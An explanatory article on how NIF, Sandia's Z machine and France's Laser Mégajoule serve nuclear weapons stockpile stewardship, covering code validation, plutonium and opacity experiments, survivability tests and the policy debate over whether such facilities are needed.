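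NNSA expects about 20 percent more laser energy to produce about 300 percent more fusion energy. Yields have responded that steeply before. The December 2022 design used 8 percent more laser energy than the August 2021 design and more than doubled the yield, though changes to the capsule and the beams also helped. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) quotes John Lindl, lead author of the NIF team's review of its ignition experiments, as saying that better implosions and the stronger laser together "hold the promise of yields in excess of 30 MJ".

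The forecast is still an extrapolation, because no experiment has tested Livermore's calculations anywhere near 30 MJ. The record shot burned nearly 12 percent of its fuel. A capsule with the same amount of fuel would have to burn about 40 percent to release 30 MJ, and a capsule with more fuel would be harder to drive. The calculations have become much more reliable since 2012, when they were off by a factor of several hundred, and the December 2022 result came close to the design prediction.

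## What do weapons programmes learn from these experiments?

For most weapons experiments, the yield matters less than whether scientists predicted the result correctly. The United States no longer explodes warheads to see whether they work, so it relies heavily on computer simulations. Experiments at NIF and similar machines test parts of those simulations.

### From a laser shot to the president

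A weapons code, the program that simulates a nuclear explosion, divides a warhead into many small cells and calculates how the material in each cell moves, heats up and exchanges radiation with the cells around it. Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the device for the 1952 Mike explosion, writes in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997) that a fine calculation for a perfect sphere might use 1,000 points along the radius, while a warhead shaped like an American football needs about a million points. If a part has warped or corroded on one side, the warhead is no longer symmetrical and the calculation needs about a billion.

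Calculating more points in a simulation does not correct errors in its physics. A weapons code needs data on how strongly each material resists compression and how easily X-rays pass through it, at temperatures and pressures that few machines can reach. Some processes, such as the mixing of two materials during an implosion, are too complicated to calculate from basic laws, so programmers use approximations and adjust them to fit measurements. The National Research Council committee that reviewed NIF in 1997 wanted these approximations calibrated against data from the whole range of conditions the code has to cover.

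An experiment usually isolates one of these ingredients. Researchers measure it in a shot, simulate the same shot with the code and compare the results. If the results disagree, they look for an error in the material data or the approximations. They can then simulate a warhead with the improved code and compare the output with records from the more than 1,000 nuclear explosions that the United States conducted before 1992. In *Ignition Experiment Advances Stockpile Stewardship Mission* (Rhien, 2023), Mark Herrmann, who directs Livermore's weapon physics programme, says that experiments also test what scientists think they learned from those explosions.

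The simulations are one part of a yearly assessment of each type of warhead. Inspectors also take warheads apart to look for damage. Garwin wrote in 1997 that they were bringing back 11 of each type every year. Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's work. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Deterrence* (2026), the laboratory finished its thirtieth assessment cycle in fiscal year 2025, covering the B83 bomb and the W80-1 and W87-0 warheads. The laboratory directors, the commander of US Strategic Command and the secretaries of energy and war then send their judgements to the president in letters, a practice that goes back to the mid-1990s, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The state of the nuclear stockpile*.

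The laboratory must also certify a new or altered warhead, which means formally judging that the design meets the military's requirements. Livermore is developing the W87-1 for land-based missiles and must certify it without a nuclear test.

The extrapolation from a laser target to a warhead is the hardest part to check. A code that matches a laser shot has its physics about right under the conditions of that shot, but a warhead is far larger and may reach conditions that no shot has produced. How much an experiment adds to confidence in the warhead depends on how close its conditions are to the warhead's.

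### Plutonium under pressure

In the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, chemical explosives compress a pit, a sealed metal shell with plutonium inside. Computer simulations of this compression require plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature.

Researchers can get part of this relation by sending a shock wave through a sample. If the shock travels at speed $U$ and leaves the material behind it moving at speed $u$, conservation of mass and momentum give the new density and pressure:

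$$\rho=\rho_0\,\frac{U}{U-u},\qquad P-P_0=\rho_0 U u,$$

where $\rho_0$ and $P_0$ are the density and pressure before the shock. Instruments can measure both speeds, but neither equation contains the temperature. Two models of plutonium can therefore agree with the measured pressure and density and still disagree about how hot the metal is.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes temperature measurement as a gap in experiments at hundreds of gigapascals, or millions of times atmospheric pressure. A campaign over several years at NIF has now produced a way to measure temperature in these experiments, including in plutonium. The method, extended X-ray absorption fine structure (EXAFS), uses X-rays to knock electrons out of atoms in the sample. Each electron behaves as a wave that partly bounces off the neighbouring atoms, which leaves small ripples in the spectrum of X-rays the sample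 absorbs. Hotter atoms vibrate more and blur the ripples, so weaker ripples indicate a higher temperature.

These experiments do not need fusion, because the laser only has to compress a small sample and produce X-rays to probe it. The laboratory also expects the measurements to help with fusion targets and with the study of planets, whose interiors reach similar pressures.

### Following the X-rays

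In a thermonuclear weapon, X-rays carry energy from the first stage to the second, so designers need to know how different materials absorb them. This property, called opacity, changes with temperature and density. If X-rays pass through a sample of thickness $L$ and density $\rho$, the fraction that gets through is

$$\frac{I}{I_0}=e^{-\kappa\rho L},$$

where $\kappa$ is the opacity. A small error in $\kappa$ can matter a great deal in thick material, because the loss is exponential.

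JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, described one test of the theory in its *Inertial Confinement Fusion (ICF) Review* (Hammer, Dyson and colleagues, 1996). Researchers at the Nova laser put a sample in a hohlraum and heated it to several hundred thousand degrees. They focused a separate laser beam on another target to make a tiny, bright source of X-rays, and recorded the spectrum of the X-rays that passed through the sample. The shape and strength of the spectrum depend strongly on temperature, so the recording also showed how hot the sample was. The researchers needed to know this because an error in the temperature could have made a wrong opacity model appear to fit the data.

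The measurements agreed very well with the numerical model. Hammer and colleagues called this an important benchmark, but warned that using the model for weapons still involved "a substantial extrapolation". They thought researchers could test the codes near weapon conditions only once NIF was built and had achieved ignition. The National Research Council expected X-ray output to rise about tenfold from Nova to NIF, and about tenfold again if NIF's targets ignited.

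The Los Alamos shot of 22 June 2025, which ignited in a windowed hohlraum called THOR and yielded 2.4 MJ, was a step towards using those extra X-rays. It showed that the source works and tested simulations of the hohlraum, but it did not yet expose materials to the escaping X-rays, which is the main use planned for it. Gibson (2025) explains in *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* that the next task is to design experiments that attach to the windows.

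### Mixing and burning

Material that mixes into the fuel cools it, both in a warhead and in a NIF capsule. According to the National Research Council, mixing and the instabilities that cause it account for much of the empirical adjustment in weapons calculations. They also determine how serious some kinds of ageing are, since an instability can start at an opened joint or a corroded surface.

Scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos imploded imperfect capsules on Nova and used the results to check codes that calculate the effects of specific ageing problems found in stockpile weapons. This link to the stockpile is unusually direct for a laser experiment, and Hammer and colleagues mention it as one of only a few cases in which fusion research helped with an urgent stockpile problem. The experiments tested whether the codes could handle defects of that general kind, but the capsules did not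 reproduce the weapons' actual defects.

NIF also lets weapons researchers study burning fusion fuel. Before its first successes, dense fuel had burned in quantity only in nuclear weapons, where instruments had to record a brief and violent event. At NIF, researchers can examine a capsule under a microscope, record its pits and specks, fire the laser, measure the burn in detail, and then repeat the shot with a different capsule. Gain varies widely between shots of the same design, which is a problem for steady energy production but a useful test of simulation codes. A code that accounts properly for mixing and burning should reproduce these differences from the flaws in the capsules and the laser pulses.

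Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) says that ignition and burn are very hard to model even on the fastest supercomputers, and expects the data to reduce uncertainty in its weapons assessments. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the data have done so, because physicists publish their comparisons of computer codes with fusion capsule experiments, but the corresponding work on warheads is classified.

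### The plutonium test of October 2025

Weapons programmes also study survivability, which is whether a warhead would still work after a nuclear explosion nearby. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Energetic laser helps test weapon survivability* gives a pre-emptive strike as one situation in which this would matter. The United States used to study the effects of such explosions in underground nuclear tests. Now it exposes parts and materials to radiation from laboratory machines, and survivability testing has become the most direct military use of NIF's ignition shots.

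In December 2022, the first shot with a gain above one included a steel sample holder about 10 to 12 centimetres from the target. A 22-kilogram case protected the holder's contents from X-rays and flying debris. One purpose of the shot was to test whether the holder would survive. It did, and its instruments gave the team one of the first signs that the fuel had ignited. Livermore planned to use the holder for samples of uranium and other materials, and for electronics.

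On 1 October 2025, the laboratory exposed weapons-grade plutonium to neutrons from a NIF fusion shot. NIF delivered about 2.06 MJ of laser light and the capsule yielded 3.6 MJ, a target gain of about 1.7. AFCEA's *LLNL Experiment Marks Major Step Forward in Nuclear Weapons Modernization* describes the shot as the first exposure of such plutonium to a pulse of thermonuclear neutrons of this kind. The samples, each weighing on the order of grams, came from a W87-0 pit from the late 1980s and a W87-1 pit that Los Alamos had recently made. Containment vessels inside the sample holder kept the plutonium sealed. After the shot, the team withdrew the holder, took it apart and analysed the samples.

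The yield gives a rough idea of the dose. At 17.6 MeV, or $2.82\times10^{-12}$ joules, for each neutron, the number of neutrons was about

$$N=\frac{3.6\times10^{6}}{2.82\times10^{-12}}\approx1.3\times10^{18}.$$

If the samples were at the same distance as the holder in 2022, and the neutrons spread evenly in all directions, the number passing through each square centimetre was

$$\frac{N}{4\pi r^2}\approx0.7\text{–}1.0\times10^{15}.$$

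Most of these neutrons carried about 14 MeV, enough to pass deep into dense metal, whereas X-rays would stop near the surface. Some split plutonium nuclei on the way, which heats the metal from inside.

The stated purpose was to assess whether US warheads could get through an enemy's missile defences to their targets. The concern must be defences that use nuclear explosions, or other nuclear explosions along the way, because an ordinary interceptor does not produce a pulse of fusion neutrons. The two samples also let researchers compare old and new plutonium. Livermore has decades of experience with the W87-0, and if metal from the new pit responds in the same way, more of that experience should apply to the W87-1.

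The test used only a few grams of plutonium, so it cannot show how a complete pit or warhead would respond. The holder's case keeps out most of the X-rays and debris, which helps researchers isolate the effect of neutrons, but a warhead near a nuclear explosion could be hit by several kinds of radiation at once. *LNLL Holds Nuclear Weapon Stress Test at NIF* (2025) says the data will go into models of how components perform under combined heat, shock and radiation. The laboratory's public description covers the exposure and its purpose, but not how the plutonium responded.

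Brunton told NIF's users in 2026 that, after several years of preparation, the facility had used ignition yields on a recent shot to support certification of the W87-1 warhead's survivability. This is a clearer connection to a particular warhead than most NIF experiments have.

### Designers who have never seen a test

During the years of nuclear testing, designers could check a prediction by exploding the device. The National Research Council hoped that NIF would provide a similar discipline, because designers would have to predict how a target would behave before the shot, in public or at least in front of their colleagues, and then be judged by the result. The committee thought that predicting a fusion capsule's behaviour was in many ways harder than making a nuclear weapon work.

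It also wrote that serious surprises at NIF might be a sign of inadequacies in the stewardship programme. A very large surprise came in 2012, when the first ignition campaign's calculations were too high by a factor of several hundred. This gave designers good reason to be humble about their codes. It did not mean that the warheads would fail, because nuclear tests had already shown that those designs worked, and a NIF capsule is less forgiving than a warhead. By the same reasoning, NIF's later successes are only limited evidence that a code is right about a warhead.

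The work can also attract people who might not otherwise join a weapons laboratory. Hammer and colleagues give the example of an X-ray laser that Livermore scientists built using Nova. The scientists split its beam, sent one part through a plasma, and recombined the parts to measure the plasma's density. The technique was useful for weapons experiments, and JASON also valued it as interesting science that would bring in good young physicists. At Los Alamos, moving staff between fusion and weapons work had led weapons designers to contribute new designs for fusion targets.

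NIF's effect on recruitment is hard to measure. Most members of the National Research Council committee trained young scientists, and they agreed that they would recommend NIF to their students over any other facility proposed for stewardship. Their opinion was informed, but they also liked this kind of physics. The committee saw a danger that NIF's appeal might make it hard for managers to keep fusion research in proportion to the rest of the programme.

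### What NIF cannot test

NIF cannot test a whole weapon, or even a scaled-down one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NIF and Stockpile Stewardship* describes the amounts of test material in NIF's weapons experiments as barely visible, although the plutonium samples used in 2025 were larger. The record yield of 8.6 MJ is only about the energy in two kilograms of high explosive.

Much of a warhead's operation also cannot be studied with the laser. Garwin counted about 4,000 parts in a typical weapon, including batteries, detonators and the systems that arm and fire it. Engineers can test most of these directly. To study how chemical explosives compress the pit, they replace the plutonium with a harmless metal and take X-ray pictures of the implosion, or use too little plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. NIF mainly helps them understand what happens next, when matter reaches temperatures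 and densities that chemical explosives cannot produce.

The number of useful shots is another constraint. According to GAO, NIF averaged 337 shots a year from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, but only a few were ignition shots. In 2023 it completed only 311 of 380 planned shots, partly because ageing equipment broke down. High-yield shots also make the target chamber radioactive. In *Plasma Science* (2007), the National Research Council expected a wait of about a week for the radioactivity to decay.

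NNSA considers NIF's yields too low for some of its questions. It wants a future machine that can produce more than 200 MJ, which it says would close significant gaps in its ability to study weapons physics under the conditions in which weapons operate. No existing facility can reach that yield, and NIF would still fall short after its planned upgrade. The laboratories are therefore already assessing warheads without some of the data they would like.

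### Could the United States manage without NIF?

The official case for NIF rested only partly on ignition. The National Research Council found in 1997 that the facility would contribute to stockpile stewardship even if its targets never ignited. It would attract and train staff, supply data on materials, test codes and heat hohlraums to temperatures that no other laboratory could reach. Ignition would also let scientists study burning fuel, especially fuel contaminated by other materials.

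NNSA came close to acting on this finding. Its budget request for fiscal year 2022 described an internal review that judged NIF unlikely to achieve ignition. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021), the review recommended doing fewer fusion experiments and more weapons and materials research. NIF did achieve ignition in 2022, but the review suggests that the agency also wanted the laser for other reasons. Measurements of opacity or compressed plutonium did not require ignition, although the October 2025 test needed the neutrons from an igniting capsule.

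However, none of this shows that NIF is necessary. Nova, Omega and other lasers had already provided relevant data on materials and instabilities before NIF opened, so Livermore's statement that only NIF can create the conditions relevant to understanding modern nuclear weapons is too strong as a general claim. It holds up much better for burning fuel. Livermore also argues that refurbishing a weapon can have unintended effects, and that its scientists need both experiments and simulations to find them.

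Garwin had a simpler plan for keeping warheads reliable, which was to inspect them carefully, replace parts that deteriorate and avoid changing the design. Under an approach called custodianship, a country could even replace the critical parts on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone had found a fault. He thought nuclear-armed states could maintain their weapons in these ways for at least several decades. Garwin accepted that better understanding and computation would add some assurance, and that they could save money by showing which parts did not yet need replacing. But he thought only a portion of NIF was directly related to maintenance, and that much of that portion had more to do with preserving expertise in case the test ban collapsed.

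He also saw a drawback in large new facilities, which compete for money and good people with the less exciting work of looking after the weapons. JASON supported NIF, but three weapons designers who advised the group were concerned about the balance of funding between present and future needs, and JASON shared their concern. Hammer and colleagues wrote that fusion research contributed almost exclusively to long-term needs, while the urgent tasks were to inspect weapons and to move manufacturing skills out of plants that had closed.

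The record since then supports Garwin on an important point. The yearly assessments began more than a decade before NIF was completed in 2009. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the United States has kept its confidence in the stockpile since 1992 without a test that produced a nuclear yield. For about half that time, it had no working NIF. In 2007 the Federation of American Scientists' *The Stockpile Stewardship Program* argued that surveillance and careful replacement of parts had kept the weapons safe and reliable, and that the country could maintain its existing weapons without NIF.

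This record is a weaker guide to the future, because the weapons are older now and few people with experience of nuclear testing remain at the laboratories. Garwin's plan also depends on making new parts to the old specifications. That is difficult when the original factories have closed, because a new factory may use different equipment and methods. Garwin gave a switch from rolled to cast plutonium as an example of a change that was not worth the risk, even with extensive computation to support it.

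Government reviews do not establish what weapons programmes learn from these experiments, partly because most were written to answer other questions. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reports that NNSA considered NIF critical to stewardship, but the audit was about technical problems and weak management. GAO's 2025 audit examined plans for repairs and upgrades. In a study of stewardship under a test ban, the National Academies said that assessing individual facilities in detail was beyond the study's mandate. JASON's 2021 review of the fusion programme came closer to answering this question. JASON recommended restoring the existing machines and planning a new one, which implies that its members found such machines valuable.

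In 1996 the Department of Energy asked JASON to identify how each part of the fusion programme contributed to stewardship. An expert can answer that question at length without considering whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. The Los Alamos Study Group, which is critical of the weapons laboratories, made a similar complaint about JASON's 1994 review in *Stockpile Stewardship*, saying that the department had asked questions to which the only likely answer was yes. The stewardship programme's founders recall in Physics Today (2016) that they recommended a major new project at each of the three weapons laboratories. Technical need alone is unlikely to have produced such an even distribution.

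Advocates of a larger programme describe the existing machines as essential. In *Inertial Confinement Fusion Is Key to America's Nuclear Deterrent*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, Creedon, Heinrichs and Remler argue that a shortage of experimental data for checking the codes is a lasting problem, and that the present machines cannot reach the conditions needed for the most demanding checks. Yet the government has continued to vouch for the stockpile without those checks, so it is hard to argue that every gap in the data threatens the existing warheads.

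The strongest argument for NIF today is that the arsenal is changing. If the United States kept its old designs and could reproduce their parts closely, Garwin's approach would probably be enough for a long time, and NIF would be a useful extra safeguard. But the W87-1 has a newly manufactured pit, and its designers have to show without a nuclear test that it will survive and work. NIF can supply some of the new evidence they need that is difficult to get elsewhere. How far such knowledge could also support entirely new warheads is a separate dispute.

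## How do the Z machine and Laser Mégajoule differ from NIF?

Sandia's Z machine and France's Laser Mégajoule do much the same work as NIF. Z drives its targets with an electric current instead of laser light. Laser Mégajoule closely resembles NIF but has a lower design energy, and it has not yet fired at fuel that could ignite.

### How Z makes its current

Z uses pulsed power, meaning it stores electrical energy slowly and releases it as a very short, very large current. Sandia National Laboratories' *How Does the Z Machine Work?* describes the equipment stage by stage.

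The energy starts in 36 banks of sixty capacitors, devices that hold electric charge. The capacitors charge side by side to 85,000 volts. Switches then connect the sixty in each bank end to end, so their voltages add up to 5.1 million volts. A capacitor stores $\tfrac12CV^2$, where $C$ is its capacitance and $V$ its voltage. Each of these has a capacitance of 2.6 microfarads, so the whole machine holds

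$$36\times60\times\tfrac12\,(2.6\times10^{-6})(85{,}000)^2\approx2.0\times10^{7}\ \text{J},$$

or 20 MJ. NIF needs 300 to 400 MJ for a shot.

Each of Z's capacitor banks takes 1.5 microseconds to reach its peak current, which is too slow for a good implosion. The bank therefore empties into a water-filled metal cylinder, which acts as a second capacitor and can discharge faster. A laser-triggered switch then passes the energy to another water-filled cylinder, which discharges faster still. The final switches are underwater gaps between electrodes. When the voltage is high enough, electricity crosses the gaps and explodes the water in its path, causing much of the mechanical shock when Z fires. After these switches, the current in each of the 36 lines rises to 700,000 amperes in 200 nanoseconds. Together, the lines can carry about 25 million amperes, close to the 26 million that Matzen, Mazarakis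 and colleagues report as Z's highest current.

The lines feed into five nested steel cones that carry the current to the target. Near the centre, the cones are only a centimetre apart. Electrons would normally jump across such a small gap at these voltages, but the current's magnetic field turns them back. The cones weigh about ten tons, and workers have to refurbish them after every shot.

At the target, the current runs along a small metal cylinder or a ring of wires. It creates a magnetic field that circles the metal and pushes it inward, an effect known as a Z pinch because the current flows along what physicists label the z axis. For a current $I$ at radius $r$, the field and its pressure are

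$$B=\frac{\mu_0 I}{2\pi r},\qquad P=\frac{B^2}{2\mu_0}=\frac{\mu_0 I^2}{8\pi^2r^2},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the magnetic constant. With 26 million amperes at a radius of 3 millimetres, the field is about 1,700 tesla and the pressure about 12 million atmospheres. If the current holds steady while the cylinder shrinks to a third of that radius, the pressure rises ninefold.

Z wastes much less energy than NIF. It can turn about 10 percent of its 20 MJ into X-rays, or about 2 MJ. Less than 1 percent of NIF's electricity reaches the target as laser light, which the hohlraum must then convert into X-rays. This efficiency is one reason Pacific Fusion wants to build a pulsed-power fusion machine.

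### What Z does with it

The simplest use of the Z machine is to squeeze a sample of material directly with the magnetic field. Matzen and colleagues report pressures of tens of megabars, where one megabar is about a million atmospheres. Operators can fire the 36 laser-triggered switches at slightly different times to control how the current rises. If the pressure builds up smoothly, the sample stays cooler than if a shock wave took it to the same pressure. Researchers can then test a weapons code under conditions that a single shock would not produce.

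Sandia National Laboratories' *Z Machine* calls this the fastest, most accurate and cheapest way to find out how materials react at high pressures and temperatures. Sandia is promoting its own machine, and lasers can reach higher pressures. But many experiments on weapons materials do not need the highest pressures, and Z can run them without using time on NIF.

For X-rays, the target is a ring of hundreds of tungsten wires, each thinner than a human hair, in an assembly about the size of a spool of thread. The current turns the wires into plasma and drives it inward. When the plasma collides with itself at the centre, it gives off the 2 MJ of X-rays, which can heat a hohlraum to about 1.8 million degrees. NIF's hohlraums reach about twice that temperature, and the radiation inside them is about 14 times as intense, because the intensity of thermal radiation rises with the fourth power of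 temperature. Z partly makes up for this with the amount of X-ray energy it produces.

X-rays are useful for survivability testing because a warhead or satellite close to a nuclear explosion in space would receive a large dose of them. Z produces mostly softer X-rays, which stop near a surface, and far fewer penetrating ones. NIF's ignition shots produce penetrating neutrons, so the two machines test hardware against different threats. According to Sandia National Laboratories, simulating weapons effects was already competing with fusion in importance within its pulsed-power programme by the 1980s, before Z existed. The laboratory had also studied Z pinches for the weapons programme since the 1960s, but its fusion researchers preferred particle beams until the 1990s. In 1997 it rebuilt one of its accelerators as a Z pinch, which became the Z machine.

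### Fusion in a metal tube

Z's main fusion method is magnetized liner inertial fusion, or MagLIF. *An overview of magneto-inertial fusion on the Z Machine at Sandia* describes how researchers fill a beryllium tube about a centimetre long with fusion fuel, apply a magnetic field along its length and heat the fuel with a laser. A current of up to 20 million amperes then crushes the tube. The first MagLIF experiments took place in 2013.

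The laser is there because a cylinder is a poor shape for compression. A sphere that shrinks to a tenth of its radius becomes a thousand times denser, but a cylinder that does so without getting shorter becomes only a hundred times denser. If no heat enters or leaves the fuel, its temperature in a shrinking cylinder follows

$$\frac{T}{T_0}=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{4/3}.$$

Heating the fuel from room temperature to 30 million degrees by compression alone would require shrinking the tube by a factor of more than 5,000, which is unachievable. If the laser first heats the fuel to a million degrees, a factor of about 13 is enough.

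Hot fuel in contact with a cold metal wall would normally lose its heat long before the tube finished collapsing. The magnetic field slows this loss because electrons and nuclei spiral around the field lines and cannot easily cross them to reach the wall. The shrinking tube compresses the field along with the fuel, so the insulation improves during the implosion. NIF's capsules implode fast enough not to need this insulation.

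In 2020, Sandia National Laboratories' *MagLIF output increases by order of magnitude* reported that a MagLIF shot had produced about $10^{13}$ neutrons, more than ten times the output of two years earlier. The fuel was deuterium without tritium, which fuses much less readily. Deuterium nuclei fuse in two ways, only one of which makes a neutron, and each neutron counted corresponds to about 7.3 million electronvolts of fusion energy. The actual yield was therefore only about 12 joules. Sandia estimated that an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium could have given up to a hundred times as many neutrons, which would mean

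$$10^{15}\times17.6\ \text{MeV}\approx2.8\ \text{kJ}.$$

Even this hypothetical yield is about 3,000 times smaller than NIF's record of 8.6 MJ. Matt Gomez, who led the experiments, put break-even "two orders of magnitude away" in *Record neutron numbers at Sandia Labs' Z machine* (2020). A hundred times 2.8 kJ is 280 kJ, much less than the 20 MJ stored in Z's capacitors, so he cannot have meant facility gain. Simulations suggested that another tenfold increase was possible on Z itself with more current, a stronger magnetic field and more laser heating. Gomez was pleased that theory had accurately predicted the improvement so far. That is a good sign for the next step, although similar predictions for NIF were badly wrong closer to ignition.

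### France's last tests and the Simulation programme

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, does civilian energy research and designs the country's nuclear warheads. According to CEA (2026), the commission started a programme called Palen in 1991, before the test ban, to prepare for limits on testing. France suspended its tests in April 1992, and the CEA began preliminary work on Laser Mégajoule in 1993, shortly after Nuckolls and his colleagues won approval for NIF's design.

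The suspension was a problem for the CEA because its newest warhead, the TN75, was so optimized that small changes in manufacture could matter, and simulations were too uncertain to show which ones. Weapons designers wanted a "robust" design that better tolerated such changes, but they had to test it first. President Jacques Chirac agreed to a final series of tests despite strong opposition, especially abroad. France carried out six explosions between September 1995 and January 1996, bringing its total since 1960 to 210, and launched the Simulation programme in April 1996. It has since dismantled its test sites.

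The programme combines equations for the physics of weapons, simulation on supercomputers and laboratory experiments. The experiments study a warhead's operation in two phases. Epure, a machine in Burgundy, takes X-ray pictures of the chemical explosion that starts the process, using the same substitutes for a full plutonium pit as American laboratories. Britain shares Epure under a treaty signed in 2010, although each country runs its own experiments there. Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux, is used to study the later phase, when fusion takes place.

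France has used the Simulation programme to introduce new warheads, whereas Garwin advised keeping old designs and replacing their parts. An airborne warhead entered service in 2009, a submarine warhead in 2016 and a new version of the submarine warhead in 2025. Denis Vacek, who directs the programme, argues that nobody can rebuild something as complicated as a warhead identically, because the factories change and so do the missiles that carry it. The designers also adapt each generation to changes in enemy defences. According to a 2008 government white paper quoted in CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026), the programme is not meant to develop new families of nuclear weapons. The new warheads are consistent with that policy only if they count as adaptations of a design that France had already tested.

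CEA describes the 2009 warhead as the first in the world developed and guaranteed entirely by simulation. This somewhat overstates the role of simulation, because the robust design went through the final test series, and Vacek's programme still uses the records of past explosions as the final check on its simulations.

Laser Mégajoule had little to do with the first two of these warheads. It fired its first eight beams at a target in October 2014, five years after the airborne warhead entered service, and had only sixteen beams by the end of 2016. A smaller prototype laser had been running since 2002, but France evidently certified new warheads without a laser of NIF's size. France could have used more of Laser Mégajoule's results for the 2025 warhead.

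### A smaller laser than planned

Laser Mégajoule uses indirect drive, as NIF does, with gold hohlraums. In *Le projet d'installation laser mégajoule (LMJ) du CEA-DAM*, Schirmann and André (1997) proposed a 1.8 MJ laser, which they considered the minimum for burning a small quantity of deuterium and tritium. *The megajoule laser program* (2006) described a machine under construction with 240 beams and about 2 MJ. The finished version has 176 beams and a design energy of 1.3 MJ. In *Laser fusion, with a difference*, the journalist Daniel Clery gives its cost as €3 billion.

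The CEA mounted the last of the laser equipment in December 2025, but having all the beams in place is different from being able to use them at full energy. Palmier, Airiau and colleagues, in *The Laser Megajoule Facility Status Report*, expected 152 beams to be operational at the end of 2025. They give both the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 for bringing the rest into use. The CEA had also been running each beam at half its design energy, or 3.75 kilojoules, to reduce wear on the final optics while engineers installed the remaining beams. At that setting, 152 beams deliver

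$$152\times3.75\ \text{kJ}=570\ \text{kJ},$$

less than a third of the energy NIF used for its first ignition shot. Full-energy trials on a few groups of beams in 2023 caused no abnormal damage to the optics. NIF's experience suggests that damage may become a bigger problem once every beam runs at full energy, shot after shot.

Even so, the CEA has already started to use the laser for the same kinds of weapons research as NIF and Z. Palmier and colleagues report its first measurements of materials at pressures above 100 megabars. A new instrument called DIADEM holds four samples about ten centimetres from the target and records the electromagnetic pulse that X-rays produce in them, a form of survivability testing.

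Laser Mégajoule's fusion work is at a much earlier stage than NIF's. Its first fusion experiments took place in October 2019. Since 2023, researchers have used 80 beams and 260 kilojoules to implode plastic capsules of deuterium gas, mainly to study how evenly the capsules collapse and how much laser light scatters back. Some experiments used hohlraums shaped like a rugby ball, which have less wall to heat than a cylinder of the same length and width. None has yet used tritium or frozen fuel, so these shots could not ignite.

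Ignition remains a goal for Laser Mégajoule, but probably not for this decade. The laser's first phase excludes tritium and frozen fuel, and the CEA expects to keep adding instruments for that phase until the end of 2029. It has not yet installed the system that would position a frozen target.

The lower design energy will make ignition harder. NIF first ignited a capsule with about 1.9 MJ, and Laser Mégajoule's maximum will be 1.3 MJ, nearly a third less. The French team can learn from NIF's mistakes, and the latest American capsules produce far more fusion energy from the same laser energy than the early ones. However, nobody has shown that such a capsule would ignite with 1.3 MJ. Clery reported in 2015 that the French had chosen to put weapons research first, whereas NIF had begun with a push for ignition. That choice now looks sensible, because NIF's early campaign missed its goal by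 a wide margin, and researchers can still use a laser that cannot yet achieve ignition to measure opacities and compress metals.

### PETAL and the universities

Alongside its main beams, Laser Mégajoule has a separate laser called PETAL, which the Aquitaine region, the French government and the European Union paid for. PETAL's pulses are thousands of times shorter than those of the main laser. According to CEA's *LMJ-PETAL User Guide* (2024), it can deliver up to 600 joules in as little as half a picosecond (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second). Its power is then

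$$\frac{600\ \text{J}}{0.5\times10^{-12}\ \text{s}}=1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{W},$$

or 1.2 petawatts, about three times the peak power of all the main beams together. The total energy is small, but such an intense pulse can produce beams of protons or hard X-rays. Researchers can use these to take pictures of a target while the main beams compress it.

The combined facility is open to academic researchers for 25 percent of its experimental time. A private association runs the calls for proposals, and an international committee of scientists selects the experiments together with the CEA. The first call, in 2014, drew 16 proposals and led to four experiments. The second drew 9 proposals, of which three were selected, and the third drew 14, of which four were selected. The successful groups included teams from Oxford, Osaka, the University of Alberta and Livermore. Their experiments ranged from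 magnetic fields in space to the behaviour of iron deep inside large rocky planets.

A quarter of the time amounts to few shots, because each campaign has at most six. If each of the 11 successful proposals from three calls over six years had received one full campaign, the total would have been 66 shots, about as many as NIF fires in ten weeks. Progress has also been slow. The first academic shots came three years after the first call, and the CEA postponed some later experiments because debris from an instrument might have damaged the facility.

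Outside researchers have to work around military secrecy too. The CEA can refuse to admit a visitor without giving a reason, bans mobile phones on the site and allows no more than four outside users to follow a shot. Its rules also specify which measurements are sensitive:

| Measurement | Open | Limited | Sensitive throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to pressure | Elements up to lutetium (atomic number 71) | Elements 72 to 91, up to 10 megabars | Uranium, plutonium and other elements above 91 |
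| Opacity | Elements up to krypton (atomic number 36) | Heavier elements, up to about 580,000 degrees | None listed |

An astronomer can study iron at any temperature or pressure the laser can reach. Work on gold, a common hohlraum material, becomes sensitive above ten megabars, and work on plutonium is sensitive at any pressure. These limits are unusually explicit and leave most of astrophysics and planetary science open.

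CEA's *Chocs Avancées* (2026) says research in its military division is usually dual-use, and cites the academic programme as an example. It also mentions studies of whether inertial fusion could produce energy. The CEA has another reason to welcome academics because, according to Vacek, publishing excellent science without revealing secrets makes French deterrence more credible by showing other countries how good the weapons scientists are.

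### The machines side by side

| | NIF | Z machine | Laser Mégajoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Glass laser with 192 beams | Pulsed electric current | Glass laser with 176 beams |
| Energy or current | Up to 2.2 MJ of laser light | Up to 26 million amperes, about 2 MJ of X-rays | 1.3 MJ by design, half energy per beam in 2025 |
| Shots | 337 a year on average, 2020–2024 | About one a day when running | About one a day when running |
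| Fusion record | 8.6 MJ | About 12 joules from deuterium, equivalent to up to 2.8 kilojoules with tritium | Deuterium implosions only |
| Owner | US Department of Energy, through NNSA | US Department of Energy, through NNSA | CEA |
| Main mission | Stockpile stewardship | Stockpile stewardship | Guaranteeing French warheads without tests |
| Outside access | National user facility, open to proposals from outside scientists | Some shots for university research | 25 percent of experimental time, with PETAL |

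Omega, a smaller laser, has 60 beams and delivers about 30 kilojoules. It is at the University of Rochester, which makes it much easier for students and visiting scientists to use. Britain's Orion, at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Aldermaston, delivers only a few kilojoules and combines ten ordinary beams with two that produce very short, intense pulses.

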